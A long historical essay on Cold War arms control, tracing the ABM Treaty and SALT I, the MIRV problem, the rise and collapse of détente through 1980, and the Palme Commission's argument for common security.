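McNamara and Johnson both told Kosygin that they wanted to limit offensive weapons as well as defences. Johnson repeatedly asked him for a time and place to begin talks, but Kosygin answered that they should first deal with the Middle East and the war in Vietnam. In August the American ambassador in Moscow was still puzzled that Kosygin thought Washington wanted to limit defences alone. "We were not trying to freeze an advantage," he wrote to the secretary of state, in a letter held by the National Security Archive (1967).

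Soviet suspicion had some basis. Foster had disliked the combined approach only a year earlier, and the United States had far more missiles. In his *Mutual Deterrence* speech (1967), McNamara counted 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos, 656 launchers on submarines and about 600 long-range bombers. He said 400 one-megaton weapons would be enough to destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. If both sides had stopped building weapons that year, the Soviet Union would have stayed well behind.

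In a speech in San Francisco on 18 September 1967, McNamara warned of a "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon" (*U.S. Department of Defense Press Release*, University of Toronto), in which a heavy American missile defence would push Moscow to build enough missiles to overcome it. He then announced that the United States would deploy a light defence against China. Halperin (2011), in *The Decision to Deploy the ABM*, called this the most puzzling event of the affair. Johnson's fear of conservative attacks explains much of the decision. He didn't want an expensive race in missile defence during the Vietnam War, but he expected to suffer politically if he held back while the Soviet Union built its own defence.

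In July 1968 the two governments announced that they would negotiate on offensive and defensive systems together. Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia the following month, and the talks did not start until November 1969. By then Johnson had left office and the Soviet Union had largely caught up in land-based missiles. Shchukin, who had asked how anyone could forbid defence, was in the Soviet delegation.

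### How Washington arrived at low limits

Nixon had campaigned on restoring American strategic superiority, and in March 1969 his defence secretary, Melvin Laird, proposed Safeguard, a missile defence system with twelve sites. According to the historian John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), Laird and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American electronics and computing would eventually produce a much better defence than anything the Soviet Union could build. They wanted any agreement with the Soviet Union to allow all twelve sites. Secretary of State William Rogers and Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation to the arms talks, thought every deployment would unsettle the nuclear balance and wanted to stop construction at once.

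A close Senate vote in August 1969 broke the deadlock. Senators split 50–50 on the first phase of Safeguard, and Vice President Spiro Agnew cast the deciding vote. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not pay for twelve sites in the near future, while the Soviet Union could build as many as it liked. They began to favour strict limits, as Smith and Rogers had all along, because these would at least hold the Soviet Union to the number of sites that the Senate would fund.

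In April 1970 the American delegation therefore proposed very low ceilings on missile defence. One version allowed each country to defend only its capital. The National Security Archive's account suggests that Kissinger expected the Soviets to refuse. Soviet leaders accepted the capital-only version in principle at once, because they had decided by then that a race in missile defence was against their interests, and the offer let them keep the system they were building around Moscow.

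Nixon and Kissinger spent much of the next two years trying to back out of their own proposal. Laird and Packard had seen signs that Congress might pay for more sites if they protected missile silos in the Midwest. In 1971 the Pentagon pressed for four American sites to one Soviet site, and American negotiators later came down to two to one. Packard and Laird then proposed thousands of short-range interceptors beside American silos, with the Soviet Union still limited to defending Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger rejected that plan because they had realized that the Soviets would accept only equality.

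The Soviet position had moved even further. At Glassboro, Kosygin had refused to discuss defences separately from offensive weapons, but by the end of 1970 his government was proposing a treaty on defences alone. Nixon insisted on limiting offensive missiles as well. Soviet missile production was running at full speed while the United States had no plans for additional launchers, so each side wanted to start with the weapons where it feared the other's lead. In May 1971 they agreed to pair a permanent treaty on defences with a temporary freeze on offensive launchers.

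According to *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter from a biography of Paul Nitze, who represented the Pentagon at the talks, Nixon and Kissinger also wanted an agreement before the 1972 campaign and cared more about that than about the details.

### What the ABM Treaty required

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. In Article I each country promised not to deploy a defence of its national territory and not to provide a base for one. The second promise mattered because the large radars such a defence needs take years to build, and a country that already had them could add interceptors fairly quickly.

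Article III allowed two small exceptions, one around the capital and one around a field of missile silos. Each site could have up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptors within a radius of 150 kilometres. By comparison, McNamara's heavier version of Nike-X would have needed 8,500 interceptors. Defending silos suited deterrence because it protected the means of retaliation and left the cities exposed. Neither government much wanted its second site, and in a 1974 protocol they reduced the allowance to one each. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow, and the United States kept one at a missile field near Grand Forks, North Dakota, where Safeguard became operational in 1975. Congress soon cut off funding because it found the system too expensive, vulnerable and ineffective, according to *Congress and Missile Defense* (2019).

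Other articles closed off ways around the limits. The two countries could not develop, test or deploy missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. They could not give anti-aircraft missiles the ability to stop long-range missiles, and they could put new early-warning radars only on the edge of their territory, facing outwards. They also promised not to transfer missile defences to other states or deploy them abroad (Article IX, text published by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library). Laboratory research remained legal, which became important when President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1983.

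Article XII relied on national technical means for verification, meaning each state's own satellites, radars and other sensors. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or deliberately hide things from them. Moscow thus agreed not to interfere with American reconnaissance satellites, ten years after Soviet officers had shot down a U-2 over Cuba. Relying on national technical means avoided the dispute over inspectors that had kept underground tests out of the 1963 test ban treaty. It also affected what the negotiators could limit, because satellite images could show how many silos and radars a country had but not how many warheads were inside a missile.

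Smith's side pointed out that a treaty banning all missile defences would have been easier to check, because any test would have been a violation. But Laird and Packard wanted to keep testing, so the negotiators had to write technical definitions of what counted as an ABM radar or an ABM test, and accept a greater risk of cheating.

Article XIII set up the Standing Consultative Commission, where officials from both countries privately discussed doubts about compliance. A government could ask about a suspicious building without publicly accusing its rival. An official American history reprinted in Russian Life (2008) says that in every case the United States raised, the Soviet Union either stopped the activity or gave information that eased the concern. That history was written before 1983, when American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The Commission could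 not settle that case, and Moscow did not admit until 1989 that the radar broke the treaty.

The treaty had no end date, but under Article XV either country could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had put its "supreme interests" at risk. Soviet negotiators and Smith's allies thought the clause unnecessary. Officials at the Pentagon and on Kissinger's staff insisted on it because they hoped to return to missile defence once the technology had improved and Congress was more supportive. President George W. Bush used the clause to withdraw in 2002.

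### The Interim Agreement and multiple warheads

On the same day, the two leaders signed the Interim Agreement, which froze the number of offensive missile launchers for five years. The two documents together are known as SALT I, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks.

| Ceiling | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based intercontinental missile launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 656, or up to 710 | 740, or up to 950 |
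| Modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

A country could reach the higher submarine figure only by scrapping older launchers, so the totals stayed at 1,710 for the United States and 2,358 for the Soviet Union. Nixon could accept the smaller total because the agreement did not count bombers, in which the United States had a large lead, or warheads.

McNamara's memorandum shows that the freeze required little of the United States. In 1966, before any talks, he had projected that the country would have 1,683 long-range missiles ten years later, carrying 6,931 warheads. The Interim Agreement capped launchers at almost exactly the planned level and did not limit the number of warheads.

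MIRVs also undid some of the stability that the ABM Treaty was meant to protect. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be reasonably sure of destroying a silo. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires all 1,000 can hit only 500 silos, which leaves it with no missiles and its victim with 500. If every missile carries three warheads, the attacker can cover all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and keep 333 in reserve, so it gains by striking first. A freeze on launchers makes this worse, as Schelling recognized, because it stops the defender from adding silos while the attacker adds warheads.

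In April 1970 the United States proposed a ban on MIRVs that required inspections on Soviet soil, which Moscow had always refused. The Soviet Union proposed to ban production and deployment but allow flight tests. The Americans had already tested MIRVs and the Soviets had not, so this would have let Moscow catch up. Neither side worked hard to find a compromise. Most of the American military wanted to keep a lead that looked secure, and the first MIRVed Minuteman missiles went into service that summer.

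It lasted four years on land, until the Soviet Union deployed its first MIRVed intercontinental missile in 1974. Soviet missiles were large enough to carry more warheads than American ones. That December Kissinger told reporters he wished he had thought harder in 1969 and 1970 about a world with MIRVs. In *Diverting the Arms Race*, the historian Stephan Kieninger calls the decision Nixon's and Kissinger's "MIRV mistake". The Wilson Center's summary of his research, *The Nixon Administration, the MIRV-Mistake, and the SALT Negotiations*, even says that SALT I spurred the arms race. The freeze did give both sides a reason to put more warheads on each missile, but McNamara's projection suggests that most of the American increase was coming anyway. The stronger criticism is that the United States kept deploying MIRVs after the ABM Treaty had removed the original reason for them.

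Which country lost more is less clear than Kissinger's regret implies. In *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), the historian James Cameron points out that Soviet engineers struggled to make their MIRVs accurate enough to destroy silos, and that the Soviet Union did not have a MIRVed submarine missile until 1979. By American estimates for 1980, the Soviet Union had 75 per cent of its strategic warheads on land-based missiles, most of them in fixed silos. The United States had 24 per cent on such missiles and half on submarines. MIRVs therefore endangered a much larger share of the Soviet force than of the American one, although American debate in the 1970s focused on the threat to Minuteman.

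### Why the two governments signed

On one view, both governments had come to accept mutual vulnerability. In 1992, the political scientist Emanuel Adler gave scientists much of the credit for this. He argued that a group of American strategists and scientists had worked out the theory of arms control, persuaded officials in Washington, and then passed the ideas to Soviet colleagues at Pugwash and similar meetings.

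The documents confirm that these ideas spread among scientists and officials in both countries. *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* records that scientists who had advised three presidents argued to Johnson against a defence aimed at the Soviet Union. An agenda in the National Security Archive, apparently for a meeting of scientists from the two countries, includes a Soviet proposal to discuss reducing missile defences and "keeping them thin". Timerbaev's file contained messages that had come through Pugwash. None of this proves that scientists changed the Politburo's mind. American officials were making the same argument directly to Soviet diplomats, and Kosygin could have reached his view because of the cost alone.

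Maurer and Cameron think historians have made SALT sound too cooperative. In *Competitive arms control*, Maurer (2022) argues that American leaders used the talks largely to steer competition towards fields where the United States was ahead. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2018), Cameron's *The Double Game* looks at how Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon tried to reconcile their private beliefs about the arms race with what the public demanded. Nixon privately doubted that mutual vulnerability made anyone safer, and never spoke of "strategic stability" in his speeches about SALT. In a memorandum of May 1969, Kissinger hoped for an agreement that preserved "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best".

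On the American side, the archival evidence mostly supports Maurer and Cameron. The Pentagon changed its position each time its estimate of Congress changed, which is hard to explain if its leaders had come to believe in vulnerability. A tied Senate vote did more than Schelling's ideas to keep the limit on sites low. But Smith and Rogers did believe in stability, and their argument had also persuaded many of the senators who voted against Safeguard. The bids for advantage also failed. Laird asked for four American sites to one Soviet site, but the treaty allowed both countries the same number.

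Much less is known about Soviet motives, and Maurer describes the evidence as limited and mixed. Kosygin's remarks in London and Timerbaev's memoir both suggest that Soviet leaders wanted to avoid the expense of a race they might lose, and that they saw how defences stimulated offence. They could have held both views and still disliked being vulnerable. The Moscow system also offered some protection against the smaller forces of China, Britain and France. The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) from Kissinger's office predicted that critics would make this point, and would complain that the United States had got "a worthless ICBM defense and useless Washington defense that no one wants".

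The treaty's American supporters never had to agree on which danger was greater. Smith, who focused on the danger both countries shared, got a lasting limit on a weapon he considered destabilizing. Laird, who focused on the danger from the Soviet Union, got a cap on Soviet defences that Congress would not have let him match, and the option to withdraw later. This made the treaty possible in Washington, but it also meant that some officials who accepted it were waiting for a chance to withdraw.

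Military planners kept preparing to win a general war. Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017) reports that American war plans called for massive nuclear strikes on Soviet missile defences at the start of such a war. The treaty left the 100 interceptors around Moscow in place, so the plans did not change. General Lee Butler, who took over the American strategic bomber and missile force in 1991, was still receiving briefings on how to destroy the interceptors.

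## 1972 to 1980: détente and its breakdown

On 29 May 1972, three days after signing the ABM Treaty, Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles of Relations, which went far beyond weapons. They promised restraint towards each other and said they would try to keep conflicts elsewhere from raising tension. That week was the high point of détente, the relaxation of tension between the superpowers that lasted from about 1969 to 1979. By January 1980, Soviet troops were in Afghanistan, President Carter had asked the Senate to put aside the SALT II arms treaty, and each government believed the other had broken its word.

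### Linkage and peaceful coexistence

Nixon came to office in January 1969 thinking that Johnson had been wrong to keep arms talks separate from other disputes. Nixon (1969) wrote in *Letter From President Nixon to Secretary of Defense Laird* that Soviet leaders could not expect to benefit from cooperation in one place while exploiting tension in another. He feared they would use the talks as a "safety valve". He recalled that Johnson had quickly agreed to see Dobrynin in August 1968, thinking he wanted to set a date for a summit, but Dobrynin had come to tell him about the invasion of Czechoslovakia.

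Nixon's remedy was linkage, making progress in arms talks depend on the rival's behaviour on other matters. He wanted to time the SALT talks partly according to events in the Middle East and in the Vietnam negotiations. Kissinger told reporters two days later that political disputes had caused many dangerous moments in the past twenty years, but that it was hard to think of one caused by the balance of arms. Arms control on its own might only make those disputes safer to pursue. If fear of war restrains a rival, an agreement that eases the fear may leave the rival freer to push elsewhere. This reasoning challenged the arms controllers, whose school Kissinger had once belonged to.

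In practice Nixon was flexible. That same month he told congressional leaders that progress on political disputes was not "a condition" of progress on arms control, and the SALT talks opened in November 1969 although Soviet weapons were still reaching North Vietnam. Kissinger came to rely more on inducements. In September 1974 he explained to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that trade, credits and joint work on cancer, earthquakes and space flight would give Soviet leaders a stake in good relations, and so something to lose by returning to confrontation.

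He asked the senators to accept both that the United States and the Soviet Union were bound to compete and that neither could impose its will on the other without an intolerable risk. The United States should therefore resist pressure and reward moderation, whatever Moscow intended. He said a policy that depended on Soviet good faith would swing between "suspicion and euphoria".

Brezhnev also held both views, but he kept them separate. In Soviet usage, "peaceful coexistence" meant that communist and capitalist states would not go to war, while the class struggle continued by other means. He told the Communist Party congress in February 1976 that détente concerned relations between states and could not alter the laws of the class struggle. The Soviet leadership had told Beijing much the same in 1963. Brezhnev also wanted recognition. The Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in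 missiles, and he expected that to bring it an equal say in world affairs.

On 8 May 1972, two weeks before the Moscow summit, Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnamese ports that Soviet ships used. By Nixon's own 1969 argument for linkage, Moscow had good cause to cancel the summit, but Brezhnev still received him. The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?* cites the overlap between détente and the Vietnam War as a precedent for cooperation between rivals. That cooperation was possible in May 1972 because Soviet leaders chose not to practise linkage.

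### What the two declarations promised

Soviet officials drafted the Basic Principles, and the Americans accepted them without significant changes, according to American Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy*. The text begins with the statement that peaceful coexistence is the only possible basis for relations in the nuclear age (American Presidency Project, *Text of the "Basic Principles of Relations"*, 1972). Soviet readers recognized "peaceful coexistence" as their own doctrine, which included class struggle, while most Americans took the phrase to mean simply not fighting.

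The second principle caused the most trouble. It said that seeking "unilateral advantage" over the other side, even indirectly, was incompatible with peaceful relations. Washington read this as a limit on Soviet activity in Africa, Asia and the Middle East. Moscow held that aid to a revolution did not count, because revolutions grew out of a country's own conditions. The document did not specify what counted as an advantage or who would decide.

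Soviet leaders valued the same passage for another phrase, which based each side's security interests on "the principle of equality". They took this to mean that the United States would no longer settle regional conflicts without them. Nixon had conceded equality in missile defences, but he did not intend to share influence in the Middle East. The first principle also promised non-interference in internal affairs, which Soviet officials soon quoted to Americans who raised the treatment of Soviet Jews.

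The two governments even disagreed about what kind of document they had signed. Georgi Arbatov ran the Soviet institute that studied the United States, and he wrote with official approval. In *Arbatov on Soviet-American Relations* (1973), he treated the document as a statement of international legal principles. Kissinger told the Senate that the principles were not a legal contract. He called them "an aspiration and a yardstick" for judging Soviet behaviour, and said the United States had never intended to rely on Soviet compliance with all of them.

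The second declaration began in the spring of 1972, when the Soviet Union proposed that it and the United States renounce using nuclear weapons against each other. NATO planned to use them first if it was losing a conventional war in Europe, so the promise would have undercut the alliance's strategy. China might also have concluded that the United States would stand aside if the Soviet Union attacked it. Kissinger spent a year weakening the proposal, and the British diplomat Thomas Brimelow did much of the redrafting.

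Nixon and Brezhnev signed the *Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War* in Washington on 22 June 1973. It made removing the danger of nuclear war "an objective of their policies". Under Article II, each side agreed to refrain from the threat or use of force against the other, its allies and other countries "in circumstances which may endanger international peace and security". Each government could decide for itself whether such circumstances existed. Article IV was more definite, requiring the two sides to begin "urgent consultations" immediately if a dispute anywhere appeared to risk nuclear war between them. Article VI left their obligations to allies unchanged.

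### The October war and the nuclear alert

The night after the signing, Brezhnev kept Nixon up late at Nixon's house in California to warn him that war might break out in the Middle East unless the superpowers pushed for a settlement. Nixon agreed that the matter was urgent but would not decide anything that evening, and Kissinger complained that the Soviets had raised it without warning. *The October War and U.S. Policy* (Burr, 2003) describes the meeting from Kissinger's record. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October.

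American critics of détente soon charged that Moscow had broken the new agreement by failing to warn Washington. President Anwar Sadat of Egypt had told the Soviet ambassador on 3 October that war was coming, without giving the date, and Moscow began to evacuate its citizens. When a colleague asked Gromyko whether the evacuation might alert the Israelis and the Americans, he answered that Soviet lives were more important, according to the Pentagon history *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*, by the OSD Historical Office. The agreement probably did not oblige Moscow to warn Washington. Article IV applied only to a conflict that appeared to carry a risk of nuclear war, and Moscow could say that it had seen no such risk.

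American conduct was no more faithful to the declarations. Kissinger negotiated a ceasefire in Moscow, and the UN Security Council adopted it on 22 October. He then stopped in Tel Aviv and told Prime Minister Golda Meir that Washington would not protest violently if the fighting continued overnight. He expected a delay of a few hours, but Israeli forces fought on for days and encircled Egypt's Third Army, which he had not wanted. He did want to reduce Soviet influence, a clear case of seeking unilateral advantage. Burr's documents show he believed the war had put the United States in a "central position" in the region and left the Soviets "defeated".

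Brezhnev protested over the hotline. On 24 October Sadat asked for American and Soviet troops to enforce the ceasefire, and at 9:35 that evening Dobrynin read Kissinger a letter in which Brezhnev proposed a joint force and warned that if the Americans refused, Moscow would have to consider acting alone. Kissinger, the defence secretary James Schlesinger and a few other officials met in the White House. Nixon was upstairs, distraught over the Watergate scandal, and nobody woke him. At 11:41 p.m. the group raised the readiness of American forces around the world to DEFCON 3, the highest level since the Cuban crisis. They recalled 75 B-52 bombers from Guam and ordered more aircraft carriers to the eastern Mediterranean.

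They sent a reply in Nixon's name at 5:40 the next morning, eight hours after Dobrynin's call. It threatened "incalculable consequences" and told Brezhnev that unilateral action would violate both declarations. Meanwhile, Dobrynin (1973), in *Supplement to the Record of a Conversation with Kissinger's Deputy, Scowcroft*, advised Moscow to invoke Article IV publicly and demand the reasons for the alert, so that the Soviet Union would not appear to have yielded to pressure. Officials on both sides thus saw the agreement as a way to accuse each other.

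The Americans wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders were exploiting Watergate, which the Politburo barely understood. According to the Pentagon history, Brezhnev had added the threat himself as a bluff, and his government had no serious plan to send troops. When some colleagues urged him to mobilize in response to the alert, he refused and said of Nixon, "Let him cool down and explain the nuclear alert first." Dobrynin noted in his *Record of Conversation with US Secretary of State H. Kissinger* (1973) that Kissinger had hoped for such a calm answer but wasn't completely sure he would get one. Russia Matters' *Brezhnev and Nixon* summarizes the historian Sergey Radchenko's argument that the episode was bad crisis management rather than a Soviet attempt to subvert American influence.

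Burr judges that détente prevented a serious clash. Brezhnev's behaviour partly supports this, since he did not want to wreck a relationship he had spent years building. Kissinger's theory of incentives had predicted this kind of restraint. The agreements themselves did not restrain anyone. The Security Council then sent a peacekeeping force that excluded troops from both superpowers, and Kissinger brokered the first Egyptian-Israeli disengagement largely without Moscow.

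### Congress makes its own linkage

Kissinger's opponents in Washington now used linkage against him. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik proposed denying normal tariffs and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration, mainly to help Soviet Jews whom Moscow would not allow to leave. In Time's *The Detente Dilemma*, Kissinger said that quiet diplomacy had already raised Jewish emigration from 400 in 1968 to 35,000 by 1973, and that the Soviets had promised to allow 45,000.

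Kissinger also had stronger arguments. Moscow had accepted the trade terms in 1972, when nobody raised its domestic practices, so adding a condition later made the United States look unreliable. The benefit was also too small to win much in return, because more than 100 countries already had the same tariff status. JTA's *Kissinger; Dire Consequences if Congress Erects Trade Barriers Against USSR* (1974) reported that he warned senators in March 1974 that détente might collapse and the danger of nuclear war might increase.

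The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and was by then a leading dissident, took Jackson's side. He told Congress in 1973 that détente would be dangerous if the Soviet Union stayed closed, because the outside world could not trust a country that hid so much from its own people. His point applies to arms control as well as human rights, because satellite images could show how many silos there were but revealed little about what a secretive leadership intended.

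President Gerald Ford signed the Jackson-Vanik amendment into law in January 1975. Moscow cancelled the trade agreement within two weeks, and emigration fell to about 13,000 that year. It then climbed to a record of about 51,000 in 1979, when Soviet leaders wanted the Senate to approve a new arms treaty. They were evidently willing to bargain over emigration, but not to accept a public condition that Congress had written into law.

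Brezhnev got more of what he wanted in Europe. On 1 August 1975, 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act, which declared the continent's postwar frontiers inviolable, though states could still change them by peaceful agreement. In return, Brezhnev accepted promises on human rights and contacts between people. As a confidence-building measure, the signatories also agreed to give 21 days' notice of military manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops. Many Americans accused Ford of signing away Eastern Europe, but within two years dissidents in Moscow, Prague and Warsaw were citing the Act against their own governments.

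### Angola and the argument over Soviet missiles

Portugal left its colony of Angola in November 1975 with three armed movements fighting to replace it. The CIA had been funding two of them since the summer, and South African troops had invaded to help them. Cuba sent thousands of soldiers to save the third, the Marxist MPLA, and the Soviet Union supplied weapons and later aircraft to carry the Cubans. The MPLA won. Kissinger said the Soviet and Cuban intervention violated the Basic Principles, but Soviet officials regarded it as aid to a legitimate government against South Africa. American officials exaggerated how far Brezhnev was directing events. The Cubans had decided to go before Moscow agreed.

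Linkage failed here because Kissinger had little left to withhold. Congress had already removed the trade benefits, and in December 1975 the Senate voted to cut off money for the CIA's clients. He could have suspended the arms talks, but he thought they served American interests too, and in January 1976 he flew to Moscow to continue them while Cuban troops were still fighting.

The dispute over missiles was more damaging. Between 1974 and 1976 the Soviet Union began to deploy a new generation of land-based missiles, some with several warheads each. Jackson, Nitze and other critics argued that détente had made the West complacent while the Soviet Union prepared to win a nuclear war. American military spending had fallen steeply since the peak of the Vietnam War. ChinaTalk, drawing on Brands, notes that the Soviet Union had expanded its nuclear and conventional forces while the United States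 was stuck in Vietnam, and that many Americans soon wanted military spending to rise again.

In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let a panel of outside critics write a rival estimate from the agency's own intelligence. The historian Richard Pipes chaired the panel, known as Team B, and Nitze was a member. It charged that CIA analysts had assumed Soviet planners thought like American ones, and concluded that Moscow was seeking superiority and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. The first charge was fair, since Soviet military writing did discuss victory in nuclear war and the Politburo had never publicly accepted vulnerability to nuclear attack. But Team B often filled gaps in the evidence with the worst case. When it found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines, it suggested that the system might be too secret to have been noticed. It also expected the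 Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice the actual number.

Kissinger had given the main reply in 1974. He said that when he and Nixon negotiated the Interim Agreement, the Soviet Union was adding over 200 land-based missiles a year and launching about eight missile submarines, while the United States had stopped adding launchers. The freeze therefore held back the Soviet Union, he argued. He also doubted that either country could make use of a lead, because the other would always restore the balance at a higher level of arms. His reply answers the charge that SALT let Moscow build more launchers, but not the worry about warheads, which SALT I did not limit for either side. American warheads also more than doubled in the 1970s.

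Détente also did not hide the Soviet build-up, which the United States tracked by satellite throughout. The dispute was over what Soviet leaders intended, and later evidence favours the CIA's view over Team B's. In 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet military spending had grown by only about 2 per cent a year since 1976 and that weapons purchases had hardly grown at all. The critics were right that Brezhnev kept arming through détente, but they had much less evidence that he was preparing for victory. In the security dilemma, a large force built for defence looks to a rival much like one built to win a war.

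In 1976 Ronald Reagan challenged President Ford for the Republican nomination and attacked détente. On 1 March Ford announced that he would stop using the word and speak of "peace through strength" instead. He had stopped defending détente to voters, although the policy itself hardly changed at that point.

### SALT II and Afghanistan

In June 1973 the two governments aimed to sign a permanent treaty on offensive weapons in 1974, but it took five years longer. At Vladivostok in November 1974, Ford and Brezhnev agreed that each side could have up to 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, of which up to 1,320 could carry multiple warheads. In March 1977 the new president, Jimmy Carter, proposed much deeper cuts. Brezhnev, who had overcome opposition from his own military to get the Vladivostok numbers, angrily rejected them.

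Carter had renounced linkage when he took office. His advisers split over it the following winter, when Soviet arms and Cuban troops helped Ethiopia defeat a Somali invasion of its Ogaden region. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance wanted to keep the arms talks separate from African wars. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, thought the public would not accept this, and later wrote that SALT "lies buried in the sands of the Ogaden". Even if a president rejects linkage, a treaty needs the votes of 67 senators, who may withhold them because of Soviet conduct elsewhere.

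Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. It lowered the overall ceiling to 2,250 from the end of 1981 and limited land-based missiles with multiple warheads to 820. Because satellites still could not see inside a missile, the treaty counted every missile of a given type as having multiple warheads if a country had ever tested that type with them. No existing type could carry more warheads than it had in tests.

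Senate approval of SALT II was already in doubt in autumn 1979, after American officials announced the discovery of a Soviet brigade in Cuba that had been there since the early 1960s. In December NATO decided to station new American missiles in Europe to answer Soviet SS-20s. Two weeks later Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, killed its communist president, Hafizullah Amin, and installed another. Soviet records released since then suggest that the Politburo feared Amin would turn to the United States and that it expected a short operation. Carter saw the invasion as a possible drive towards the oil of the Persian Gulf. He stopped most grain sales to the Soviet Union, led a boycott of the Moscow Olympics, and on 3 January 1980 asked the Senate to delay its debate on the treaty, which it never voted on.

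Kissinger's theory was that Soviet leaders would behave well to protect what they had gained from détente. By December 1979 they had little left to protect, since they had no trade agreement and little prospect of a ratified treaty, and new American missiles were on the way to Europe.

### Which cooperation survived

The ABM Treaty stayed in force, officials from both countries kept meeting in its consultative commission, and the hotline kept working. When the Interim Agreement expired in October 1977, both governments said they would continue to respect it. They did the same with the main limits of SALT II, although that treaty had no legal force. Reagan had called it "fatally flawed" as a candidate, but in 1985 he ordered the navy to dismantle a missile submarine so that a new one would not put the United States over a treaty limit. He abandoned the limits in 1986.

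Nobody cancelled the Basic Principles or the 1973 agreement, which has no expiry date, but governments stopped expecting anything of them. This contrast suggests that narrow nuclear agreements outlast broad political ones, which is partly true. A limit of 820 missiles can survive an invasion because each side can still count the other's missiles and still prefers the limit to an arms race, while a promise of restraint loses its value once the two sides stop believing it.

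Other cases don't fit the rule well. SALT II was as narrow and technical as any treaty of the period, but a dispute over Afghanistan kept it from being ratified. The Helsinki Final Act was very broad but remained important, partly because dissidents and smaller European states had their own reasons to invoke it. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research centre the two superpowers helped found in 1972, had nothing to do with weapons and still exists, as The National Interest points out.

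Broader politics also helped produce the narrow agreements. Kissinger, in *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, recalls that in 1971 his private channel with Dobrynin produced the breakthrough on SALT in May, an agreement on access to Berlin in September and the announcement of a summit in October. Progress on one issue gave each leader a reason to settle the next. By 1980 the SALT limits still held, but the two sides were not negotiating replacements.

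## 1980 to 1982: the Palme Commission defines common security

In September 1980, eight months after Carter asked the Senate to put SALT II aside, a group of former prime ministers, ministers and diplomats met in Vienna to discuss how to revive disarmament. Olof Palme, Sweden's opposition leader and its prime minister until 1976, had invited them. He had served on the international development commission led by Willy Brandt, the former West German chancellor. Palme's press secretary, Dahlgren, recalls in *Egon Bahr und die Idee der Gemeinsamen Sicherheit* that when the commission finished, Brandt suggested Palme lead a similar one on security.

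Palme explained the Commission's timing to the UN General Assembly on 23 June 1982. In *Statement by Mr. Olof Palme*, Palme (1982) recalled that in 1980 the superpowers were exchanging little except accusations and had stopped negotiating while they kept deploying weapons. At the Commission's first meeting, someone said that the most urgent task was to save SALT II.

The Independent Commission on Disarmament and Security Issues, soon known as the Palme Commission, had 17 members, as The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Finally, a little optimism on nuclear arms reductions*. The American member was Cyrus Vance, who had resigned as Carter's secretary of state in April 1980, and the Soviet member was Georgi Arbatov, who headed Moscow's institute for the study of the United States. Egon Bahr, who had designed Brandt's *Ostpolitik*, the West German policy of making treaties with the communist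 East, was also a member, as was David Owen, a former British foreign secretary. Other members included Gro Harlem Brundtland of Norway, Olusegun Obasanjo of Nigeria, Joop den Uyl of the Netherlands, Józef Cyrankiewicz of Poland, Salim Salim of Tanzania, and Alfonso García Robles of Mexico, who had negotiated the treaty that kept nuclear weapons out of Latin America.

The commission's members all served in a personal capacity, so Vance could sign proposals that the Reagan administration would have refused. Serving in a personal capacity meant less for Arbatov, who ran a state institute in a country that allowed no independent foreign policy. Western members could probably get some idea of what Moscow would tolerate from his signature, but Moscow could learn very little from Vance's about what Washington would do.

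The commission met in Moscow, New York, Mexico and Hiroshima, where survivors of the two atomic bombings testified. It adopted its report on 25 April 1982. The commission did not try to establish "who was guilty of what", in Palme's words. Arbatov and Vance could hardly have signed the same report if it had, but critics could fairly ask whether a doctrine of security can leave out the question of blame.

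### Bahr's argument

At the end of 1980 Palme asked Bahr to think about the rules of security in the nuclear age. In a telephone interview with the sociologist Metta Spencer (*Egon Bahr, (common security idea) 1994*), Bahr said he wrote a short argument whose conclusion surprised him, left it on his table for two months, reread it and still could not find a mistake. He then showed it to the physicist and philosopher Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, who said the only mistake was that he had not thought of it himself. The commission argued over the paper at length before accepting it unanimously. Bahr told this story 14 years later and it flatters him, but Dahlgren also considers his paper the most important of the 42 that the commission received. The commission's report took its title, "Common Security", from Bahr's paper.

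With the reasons that Palme gave at the United Nations, the argument runs as follows:

1. Neither side can win a nuclear war, because each can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.
2. Neither side can protect itself alone. It cannot stop the other's missiles, and building more of its own leaves it just as exposed.
3. Each side's survival therefore depends on the other's restraint.
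4. The enemy is therefore also a partner in one's own security, and each side has a reason to want the other to feel safe.

The third step covers accidents and errors as well as the decision not to attack. People in Leningrad depended on American officers to keep control of their weapons and on American radar operators not to mistake a flock of geese for a missile, and people in Chicago depended on their Soviet counterparts in the same way. A government that fears a surprise attack may launch on a false alarm, so making a rival feel less safe can be dangerous even if the rival doesn't want to fight.

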